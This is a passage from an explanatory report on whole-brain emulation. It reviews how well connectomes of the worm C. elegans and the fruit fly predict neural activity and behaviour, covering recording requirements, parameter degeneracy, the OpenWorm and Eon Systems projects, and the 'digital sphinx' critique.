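A connectome of this ganglion would be equally accurate before and after the switch. It would show LPG's connections to both groups of neurons, but not which of them were driving the cell. Neuropeptides also spread through the tissue, so the cells that respond may be some distance from those that release them.

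### How many neurons would researchers have to record?

Activity recordings can make up for some of what a connectome lacks. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how much recording this takes when the wiring is known.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used a teacher-student design. The teacher is a simulated network that stands in for a brain, with a set of connections and separate parameters for each neuron, such as a gain and a bias (a constant input that makes the neuron more or less active). The student is a second network that has the teacher's connections but not its single-neuron parameters. They adjusted the student's parameters until its activity matched the teacher's in a sample of neurons. Because the teacher was a simulation, they could then compare the two networks in all the neurons left out of the fitting.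 Two of the teachers had wiring from real connectomes: a circuit that controls movement in the fly larva, and the adult fly's head-direction system, which tracks which way the animal is facing.

With the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar withheld the wiring, the predictions failed. So a connectome contains a lot of information about activity, but researchers need some recordings to use it.

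The difference makes sense given the number of unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million weights. If the connectome supplies the weights, and each neuron has one unknown gain and one unknown bias, only 2,000 unknowns remain. Each recorded neuron also provides some information about the others, since its activity depends on their input.

The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not its size. Dimensionality is the number of independent signals needed to describe the activity of all the neurons. If the activity of each of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of the same five signals, the network's activity has five dimensions, and adding another 10,000 neurons that mix those signals would not increase the number to record. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next.

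This is one of the more encouraging results for emulation, but it comes from favourable conditions. The student had the teacher's connection weights, whereas a real connectome gives synapse counts and a rough guide to strength. The teacher's single-neuron parameters were also fixed, whereas peptides can change those of a crab neuron. A head-direction system mainly represents an angle, so its activity has few dimensions. Activity across the whole brain of a freely moving animal probably has many more, and recording it in one situation may miss dimensions that appear in another.

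Predicting activity is also easier than recovering a model's parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings, made without disturbing the circuit, often can't determine those parameters uniquely. A model with the wrong parameters can predict ordinary activity well but fail when something disturbs the circuit. Researchers can test these ideas against actual neurons with models of real fly circuits, such as the one in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024).

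### Which parameters matter?

A missing parameter is a serious problem only if a wrong value would noticeably change the activity the modeller needs to reproduce. In the two-neuron circuit, the product ab matters because it determines how fast the activity fades. The ratio a/b has no effect on neuron 1 from the starting point in the table, so a modeller who needed only that activity could ignore it. But the ratio does affect neuron 2, and it affects how neuron 1 responds when neuron 2 receives a stimulus, so a modeller who needed either of those would have to know it.

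How precisely a modeller needs to know the weights also varies from circuit to circuit. If both weights equal w, and w is between 0 and 1, the slowest part of the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). With τ at 20 milliseconds and w at 0.5, this is 40 milliseconds, and overestimating the weights by 10% raises it only to 44. With w at 0.9, it is 200 milliseconds, and the same 10% error raises it to two seconds. Copying a circuit that holds on to a signal by exciting itself could therefore require very accurate weights.

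Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, compared the importance of synapses and cell properties in the pyloric circuit. They generated 100 models with similar rhythms but very different parameters. Each model had 27 intrinsic conductances, which belong to the cells' own ion channels, and seven synaptic ones. They changed all the intrinsic conductances by random amounts, up to a set limit, and checked whether the rhythm survived. They did this 1,000 times at each of several limits, then did the same for the synaptic conductances. In all 100 models, changing the intrinsic conductances disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synaptic ones.

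This comparison is slightly unfair, because changing 27 numbers gives more chances to disrupt the rhythm than changing seven. But Fournier and colleagues also varied only two conductances at a time in two of the models. The rhythm persisted in 49% to 61% of the tested range for pairs of sodium and potassium conductances within a cell, and in 62% to 94% for pairs of synapses. So the difference is not just due to how many numbers were changed, although sodium and potassium are the largest conductances and might be unusually important.

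If other circuits are similar, this is a problem for connectomics, because electron microscopes don't show ion channels. But the pyloric circuit may be a special case. All its synapses are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect as the receiving neuron approaches its lowest voltage. Fournier and colleagues accept that circuits dominated by excitation might be more sensitive to synaptic strength, and recommend repeating the analysis on a model of the cortex or hippocampus.

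Modellers can also estimate the whole range of settings that fit the data instead of searching for a single best one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) did this for 31 parameters of the pyloric circuit, using an artificial neural network to learn which combinations were consistent with recordings. Such an estimate shows which parameters can vary freely, which must stay close to a particular value, and which can change only if others change to compensate.

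### How much of a connectome does one behaviour need?

Neurons, like parameters, may matter for one task and not for another. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a simulated nervous system can lose before it fails at a given task. The search removed neurons by holding their activity at zero. It always kept the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons that produce the output, because removing them could make the problem easier by eliminating the task. The study then retested the best reduced circuits with parameter sets the search had not used.

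Their most detailed test used another team's simulation of walking circuits in the fly's nerve cord, with 4,604 neurons. That team had reported that 148 of the neurons were enough to produce a walking rhythm. These were one stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the reduced circuit with 32 new sets of parameters, and it passed every time. The rhythm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.017. When they removed any one of the three interneurons, the circuit failed in all 32 runs. It also failed when they replaced one of the three with its partner of the same cell type on the other side of the body.

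The five pyloric circuits shared their synapses but not their activity. In the walking simulator, by contrast, a basic rhythm survives within the sampled range of parameters as long as three particular cells are present. But the test is easy to pass, because the motor neurons only have to oscillate, not move six legs in a coordinated way. Mahdavi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is circular, since the other team had found the 148 neurons using the same simulator and the same criterion.

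They call the circuit "certified", but this means only that a statistical estimate put its average loss within a limit of 0.05. The loss in the worst of the 32 runs was 0.332. The circuit passed without a fourth interneuron, but adding one cut the worst loss to 0.004. A search for the smallest working circuit would discard this cell, although it makes the rhythm much more reliable.

The set of neurons in the best solutions depended on the task. One version required a strong average rhythm across the active motor neurons, and another required enough individual motor neurons to oscillate. Apart from the interface neurons, the best solutions contained ten neurons for the first task and four for the second, with only three in common. If two such similar ways of scoring the same motor activity need different cells, we can infer little from a small circuit for one behaviour about how much of the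 connectome an animal needs for everything it does.

Mahdavi and colleagues also built a model of the male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, with 176,422 units and an interface of all 17,937 sensory neurons and all 815 motor neurons. The effect of removing other neurons depended heavily on which ones they removed. The model could lose 62,844 of them, about 40%, and lose only 0.007 of its response score, but it lost 0.727 on average when the same number were removed at random.

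The interface plus just 93 other neurons was enough to pass the paper's test, which allows the model to lose up to half of its response score. This reduced network lost 0.462, so it is a poor copy even of the full model. The interface alone lost 0.746 and failed every time, so the 93 neurons do contribute something. The full model is itself a simulation, not a recording from a fly. Mahdavi and colleagues took the signs of the connections from predicted neurotransmitters, gave every neuron the same constant background input, and chose an overall scale for the weights that kept the activity in a convenient range.

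Choices like these can change the result. In a smaller test on 2,488 neurons from the nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues first made every neuron excitatory. The interface alone then reproduced about 37% of the full network's response, so most of the response depended on the other 2,416 neurons. They then used predicted neurotransmitters to make some neurons inhibitory, and also changed the scaling of the weights. With the same wiring, the interface alone now reproduced about 95% of the response, and almost all of the other neurons' connections had become irrelevant to the task.

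## What happened when the worm's wiring was simulated?

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard test case for whole-brain emulation because it is the simplest animal whose full wiring diagram has been available for decades. Its 302 neurons have about 5,000 synapses, according to Scientific American. Biologists can combine measurements from many worms because they can match each neuron in one worm to its counterpart in another. The worm is also transparent, so they can watch and stimulate its neurons with light. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the map John White and colleagues published in 1986 left a large gap in the nerve cord. Forty years after that map, researchers do not accept any model as an emulation of the worm.

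### Early attempts

A 2025 history in the magazine Asterisk begins with a 1991 model of the worm's crawling. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement. They had no measurements of the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke on the head. Suzuki and colleagues did much the same with a genetic algorithm in 2005.

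The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project. On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, and by early 2011 he and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson had a team. Their 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes how they connected a simulation of the worm's body moving through fluid or gel to software for building networks of its neurons.

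In late 2014 Science Alert announced that an international team had uploaded a worm to a computer. The blogger Jeff Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the team had built a robot that could do some of the things a worm does. As far as Kaufman could tell, the robot's builder had set every connection strength to +1 or −1. In 2015 Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be.

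David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought a connectome was the wrong place to start, comparing it to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the component symbols. Dalrymple's project, Nemaload, was meant to disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. In 2011 Dalrymple put the chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020.

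Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and by 2020 there was still no simulation. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a LessWrong post that collected these forecasts, quotes Dalrymple as saying that $1 million in seed money would have kept Nemaload going. Dalrymple's forecast was badly wrong, but the diagnosis has held up better. A decade later, another team ran a large experiment of the kind Dalrymple had wanted.

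### Stimulating neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons carried a protein system that activates a neuron when purple light hits it, an indicator that glows more brightly as calcium rises inside an active neuron, and coloured labels that identify each neuron.

The researchers held each worm still, but awake, under a microscope. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded how the others responded. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and averaged the results. The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

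In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs joined by a direct synapse were the most likely to pass, and pairs separated by more steps in the wiring diagram were less likely to, so the wiring clearly mattered. But in a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, Randi and colleagues were confident that stimulating one neuron did not affect the other.

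They then built a model to predict responses from the wiring. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, estimated signs from gene expression, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses tended to have larger responses in real worms. Across all pairs, though, the model's R² was below zero, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Refitting the strengths and signs to the recordings, without adding connections, improved the match, but it remained poor.

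Part of the discrepancy came from neuropeptides, which neurons can release outside their synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this kind of release. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses fitted the wiring slightly better.

The neuron RID shows how much a connectome can miss. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants they responded weakly or not at all. All three also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through peptides, and their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs. Peptides can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. The neuron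 AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but a peptide makes it excite AIY instead.

The added genes made these worms sluggish, with an average speed of 0.02 or 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms. The responses also varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign. Some of the model's assumptions could also be wrong, which might partly explain the poor predictions.

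The same laboratory then compared the overall organisation of the two networks. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted 188 head neurons into groups, first by their wiring and then by their measured signals. The 20 groups based on wiring mostly did not match the six based on signals. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, was among the best-connected in both networks.

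### How the wiring can still predict activity

Signalling can differ from the wiring diagram even when every signal travels through the wiring. In a three-neuron version of the earlier firing-rate equations, suppose A excites B with a weight of 0.8 and B excites C with a weight of 0.5. If a steady stimulus holds A at 1, B settles at 0.8 and C at 0.4, even though no synapse connects A to C. If A also inhibits C directly with a weight of −0.4, the two effects cancel and C settles at 0, so stimulating A has no lasting effect on C despite the synapse between them.

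For a whole network with a table of weights W and a steady input u, the settled response is

x = u + Wu + W²u + W³u + …

provided that the sum converges. Each extra term adds the paths that are one synapse longer. The atlas measures something like the whole sum, whereas a connectome shows only which entries of W can differ from zero. Most of those entries are zero, but the sum can still link neurons all over the network.

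Members of the Princeton laboratory that made the atlas used this idea in a November 2024 preprint, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. They fitted a linear model with random noise to part of the atlas data, allowing nonzero weights only where the connectome has a synapse. They then stimulated the model's neurons and compared the responses with recordings from worms they had not used for fitting.

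| | Model based on anatomy (2023) | Fitted model (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which weights can differ from zero | Those with synapses in the connectome | Those with synapses in the connectome |
| Strengths | Synapse counts | Fitted to recordings |
| Signs | Estimated from gene expression | Fitted to recordings |
| Match to measured responses | R² below zero | 92% as good as the responses' own reproducibility |

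This result depended on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model performed much worse. Adding connections that the connectome does not contain did not improve the model's performance.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Synapse counts poorly predict how strongly one neuron affects another, but the connectome narrows down the possible weights enough that they can be inferred from recordings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same in their simulated networks. It is less clear why Randi and colleagues gained so little from refitting the connection strengths and signs. Their refit relied on simplifying assumptions, and the later model probably benefited from learning more of its dynamics from the data.

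The 92% figure is also relative to how consistently the worms themselves respond. If the responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another, a model at 92% of that level would score 0.46. Since the responses vary so much, a model can come close to that level and still miss a lot about any particular worm.

The 2024 result suggests that peptides account for only a small share of the signalling. But Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that peptides may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between animals could hide some of their effect.

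A fitted model could also wrongly represent a peptide's effect as the effect of a chain of synapses. Mutants that can't release peptides would reveal the error, because a model that reproduced URX's response to RID through synapses alone would wrongly predict that the response survives in them. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the source of the model's causal effects is hidden inside the model, and suggested testing it on a better-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system.

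Worm wiring does not seem to be especially good for computing in general. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used several worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage. Randomised networks of the same size often did better on the test tasks. This doesn't conflict with the shuffling result, because a connectome can be the right one for predicting a worm's activity without being the best one for tasks unrelated to what the worm does.

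### A worm with a body

The fitted model predicts neural activity but has no body. In December 2024, a group in Beijing led by Lei Ma published BAAIWorm, which models both neural activity and a body. It has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45%, well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* nevertheless describes it as simulating the entire 302-neuron system.

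The neurons are much more detailed than those in the Princeton model. Each has separate compartments for its cell body and branches, and its electrical properties are based on experiments. The group adjusted the connection weights and synaptic delays until the simulated activity resembled that measured in real worms. The body is made of 3,341 small tetrahedra, has 96 muscles, and moves through a simulated fluid.

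BAAIWorm runs in a closed loop, with a food-concentration gradient as its sensory input. It reproduces the worm's style of locomotion, and disrupting the model's synaptic connections changes how it moves. The model is a considerable technical achievement, but its sensory inputs are simplified, and many different sets of synaptic weights might have produced similar movement.

The model also can't learn, because its weights are fixed after fitting. Real worms can learn within a minute, and *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* cites evidence that their memories can last up to a day.

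### The trained-worm test

In a 2014 post, Kaufman proposed a test of whether a simulated worm retains what the real worm learned. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate worms from both groups. If each simulated worm responded as the original had been trained to, the scan would have captured something the animal learned. Kaufman also wanted the simulated worms to be capable of similar learning themselves.

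This is a good test because a generic model can't pass it. Worms can learn to seek out a temperature they associate with food, and Kaufman points out that they do so without growing new neurons or connections. Two groups with opposite training could have the same wiring diagram, and a model built only from that diagram would predict the same behaviour for both. To build a model that passes, modellers would need to measure the relevant synaptic strengths, or whatever else the training had changed, in each worm.

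No worm model has passed either part. BAAIWorm combines data from many sources to represent a typical worm. The Princeton model comes closer to real neural activity, but it uses one set of weights for all the recorded animals, and those weights do not change with experience.

Passing the test would be strong evidence that a scan can recover a memory, but it would not show that the whole model was right. If researchers already knew that a particular kind of training changed one synapse, they could pass by measuring only that synapse. A more demanding test would use several kinds of training and hide from the modellers which kind each worm had received.

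### The plan to record everything

*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) proposes scaling up the stimulation experiments enough to model the whole worm. The model would treat each neuron as a function that turns the activity of its inputs into an output, including the effects of peptides. Researchers would measure every neuron's function, then connect the functions to each other and to a simulated body.

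To find out how a neuron combines its inputs, researchers would have to stimulate neurons together as well as one at a time. Haspel and colleagues suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-activated protein. Most worms would have the protein in one, two or three neurons, and a flash of ordinary light would stimulate a different random combination in each animal. A machine would move paralysed worms under the microscope ten at a time, and software would identify their neurons from coloured labels.

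They estimate that the project needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. The paper gives this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours. One set-up could process around 50,000 worms a year, so two could finish in about a year. The 2023 atlas already contains up to 75 hours of recordings, so the plan would mainly add a far greater variety of combinations of stimulated neurons. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how complicated worm neurons are, which nobody knows.

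Haspel and colleagues found that, in a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved predictions somewhat and artificially stimulating the neurons improved them much more. This supports the plan's emphasis on intervention, although the simulated network was linear and real neurons may not be.

After the recordings, researchers would also map the wiring and molecules of some of the worms. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter with a similar proposal, also calls for collecting all these data from the same animals. Researchers could then look for rules that predict a neuron's behavior from its molecules, and check the model by, for instance, removing an ion channel from both the model and a living worm.

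Haspel and colleagues think OpenWorm stalled because nobody had done experiments designed to produce the data it needed. "Data was the limiting factor all along," they write. The 2024 preprint is good evidence for this view. The atlas made its model possible, since the mathematics is simple and modellers had had that kind of wiring data for years. Dalrymple had understood in 2011 what sort of data to collect, so the shortage seems to have been of tools and money more than ideas.

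But more data of the same kind would not be enough to simulate a worm that learns. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum goals because it takes longer than the short recordings they can make in large numbers. Their plan could therefore succeed completely and still produce a model that fails Kaufman's test. Passing it would also require experiments on how neurons and synapses change with experience, and a rule for those changes that works in situations nobody has recorded.

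### What the worm implies for larger brains

The worm shows that a complete wiring diagram is not enough to emulate even one of the simplest nervous systems. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, or centuries away, as Kaufman suggested in 2011, because for most of the past 40 years only a few small groups worked on the problem, and they could not record from the whole worm brain while stimulating single neurons.

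Success with the worm would not transfer easily to the human brain. Researchers could not pool recordings from many people as they can from many worms, because one person's neurons do not match another's one-to-one. According to Asterisk, current optical methods can record only to a depth of about 750 microns, which leaves worms, flies and larval zebrafish as the only candidates for whole-brain recording. A human cortical neuron also has around 10,000 inputs, and Haspel and colleagues accept that using stimulation to measure how it combines them seems infeasible.

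They hope to avoid that measurement by using the worm to learn how structure and molecules determine function, and then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. This would work only if the rules carry over, and they may not. Most worm neurons do not fire the millisecond pulses that mammalian neurons use. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides may be unusually effective in such a small animal, and slower or weaker in a mammal's brain. Some of the difficulties in emulating the worm may therefore be peculiar to worms, and some people argue that worms are harder to emulate per neuron than humans. The fruit fly is a better test of whether the rules carry over, because its neurons do fire pulses and its brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's.

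## What happened when the fruit fly's wiring was simulated and given a body?

Simulating the fly's wiring has worked much better than simulating the worm's. Predictions of worm activity from synapse counts were worse than guessing the average, whereas a fly model built from little besides wiring has correctly predicted which neurons make the animal feed. Giving such models a body has produced more striking videos but weaker evidence, because separately trained software usually handles most of the leg control.

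### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a leaky integrate-and-fire model of 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of an adult female's brain. They gave every neuron the same properties, taken from earlier work: a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts, a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, and a delay of 1.8 milliseconds between a pulse and its effect. They calculated each connection's weight by multiplying its synapse count by a sign based on the predicted neurotransmitter and by the strength of a single synapse, 0.275 millivolts. Synapse strength was the only parameter they adjusted.

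Each arriving pulse adds the connection's weight to a variable g, which then pushes the voltage v:

dg/dt = −g / (5 ms)

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / (20 ms)

Solving these equations shows that one pulse through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses deliver a pulse at nearly the same time. Repeated pulses add up, so a connection of 26 synapses can make it fire if the sending neuron fires 200 times a second. Since the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, activity spreads only along fairly strong connections.

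When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 times a second, 455 did. The 455 included MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9's response depended on the actual connection strengths. With the sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation that used the real strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths.

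The group then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Some of the predictions would have been hard to make from the map alone. For example, earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and the experiments confirmed both parts.

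The model also predicted which neurons would trigger cleaning of the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, and recordings from real flies showed the same, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups should activate it. Three inhibitory neurons seem to block the second group in the model, though nobody had checked this in a fly.

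### What the accuracy figure measures

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91% agreed with experiment. The website Human Progress reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The 95% figure probably comes from one part of the study, a screen of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. For each type, the researchers compared whether the model's MN9 fired with whether a real fly lifted its proboscis.

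| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's MN9 fired | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model's MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model correctly predicted the result for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. The model also found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall score. Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84% when they left out the screen.

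These are mostly yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether the fly needs it to feed. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The comparison with the worm is not quite fair, because Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, while the fly study concentrated on two well-understood circuits with known inputs and outputs.

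The errors also followed a pattern, which may arise because all the model's neurons are silent at rest. For example, activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it may work by releasing a third neuron from inhibition. It can't do that in the model, because the neuron it inhibits is already silent.

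Another neuron, Usnea, is needed for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the neuron. The fly's wiring diagram had missed a chemical signal, as the worm's did with RID. The model also has no hunger, so it always responds to sugar in the same way, whereas a real fly's response depends on when it last ate.

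### Using a task to find the missing values

Giving every neuron the same properties is a crude way to fill the gaps in a connectome. Lappalainen and colleagues looked for better values by training a model to do what the real circuit does. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types arranged in a repeating grid. They used other data on neurotransmitters and receptors to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and synapse counts to set the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types. This left 734 unknowns, compared with more than a million without a connectome: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of one synapse for each pair of connected types.

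They showed the model scenes from Sintel, a video dataset, and adjusted the unknowns until a second, smaller network could estimate the motion in the scene from the model's activity. The second network received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. They trained 50 versions of the model this way without any recordings of neurons, then compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

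Some neurons in this system respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as sensitive to the direction of motion, and predicted that the main neurons feeding into them are not.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. A trained model given only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, also predicted activity badly. When the researchers merged the cell types into one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed type, the trained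 model did about as poorly as one with random values.

Even the full recipe sometimes produced models in which a neuron preferred the wrong direction of motion. A T4c neuron in a real fly prefers upward motion. Among the 50 trained models, T4c neurons preferred upward motion in one group, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The average error on the training task was 5.297 in the first group and 5.316 in the second, a difference of less than half a per cent, which is another case of degeneracy. The models in the second group also had the wrong preferences in two of the cell types that feed T4c. A single measurement of T4c would therefore have been enough to reject those models and correct all three cell types.

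This is the best evidence so far that wiring plus a modest amount of other information can predict the activity of individual neurons. The other information was the circuit's function, which biologists already knew. The method would be harder to use on a circuit whose function is unclear or that does many things at once.

Sparse wiring probably helps as well. In a separate test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each network's activity from its connections and its task. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. With rough estimates of the connection strengths, it was above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, and synapse counts give some information about connection strength.

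### Eon's virtual fly

Neither of these models had a body. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and published a video of the virtual animal. In the video, the fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

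Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as a combination of published parts. The brain model is by Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The visual system is by Lappalainen and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in chosen sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few output neurons, and moves the body.

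| Behaviour | Input to the brain model | Neurons that Eon read out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking towards food | Taste neurons | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for turning |
| Cleaning the antennae | Touch neurons in the antennae, set off by "virtual dust" | Antennal descending neurons |
| Eating | Taste neurons on the legs and proboscis | MN9 |
| Seeing | Activity predicted by the visual model | None with much influence on behaviour |

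Most of the neurons in the right-hand column are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn those signals into leg movements. The FlyWire map doesn't include the nerve cord, so Eon used slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers that their makers had trained to imitate walking flies. The brain model could signal for more speed or a left turn, but the controllers generated the movements of the six legs.

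Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is reasonable, but it also means that whatever turned the control signals into movement came from somewhere other than the fly's connectome. Eon also used only a handful of descending neurons as controls, while Bates and colleagues put the total at about 1,300.

The company listed most of these limits itself. It chose by hand how strongly each event should stimulate the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron should affect the body. It called the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" and said 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some behaviours. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. In its technical account, the company also warned readers not to treat the demonstration as proof that a brain's structure is enough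 to reproduce everything a fly does.

That is much more cautious than saying the company had uploaded a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual model, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Turaga added that nobody could tell whether Eon's version was more accurate than a random network, because the company had not published the details. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" as better names.

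The Transmitter also reported that Eon had joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. Eon instead describes mappings set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the training was outside the connectome.

Turaga's objection is strongest for walking, because the controllers would make the body walk for any network that sent them a suitable speed signal. The objection is weaker for eating and grooming. The earlier shuffling test suggests that a random brain would rarely pass a sugar signal to MN9. But the brain model had already linked sugar to MN9, and dust-like stimulation to the grooming neurons, before it had a body, so the video made those results easier to see but added little evidence for them.

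The model covers enough neurons to count as "whole-brain" by the 90% threshold of Zanichelli and colleagues, but "upload" also suggests that a particular fly's memories and dispositions now exist in software. Eon's model uses one female's wiring with generic cells and synapses, and can represent what she had learned only where learning changed the synapse counts.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

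About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk proves little. They put an untrained model of the *C. elegans* connectome in control of a virtual fly. The model had all 302 of the worm's neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on neurotransmitters.

The fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles and movements of its joints and body. Brunton and colleagues fed these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real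 flies.

The simulated fly walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. We therefore can't infer from this result how either animal moves.

It is easier to see why this worked by writing s for the sensor readings, x for the worm network's activity and a for the leg commands:

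x(t+1) = F(x(t), P s(t)),  a(t) = D(x(t))

The worm's wiring determines F, and P randomly mixes the sensor readings. Both stay fixed, and training changes only the decoder, D. D can work only if the worm network is in noticeably different states whenever the legs need different commands. This requirement is easy to meet because walking is a repeating cycle and the sensor readings already show where each leg is in it. The worm's neurons fired in a regular rhythm because the moving legs drove them, and the decoder learned which command to send at each point in that rhythm.

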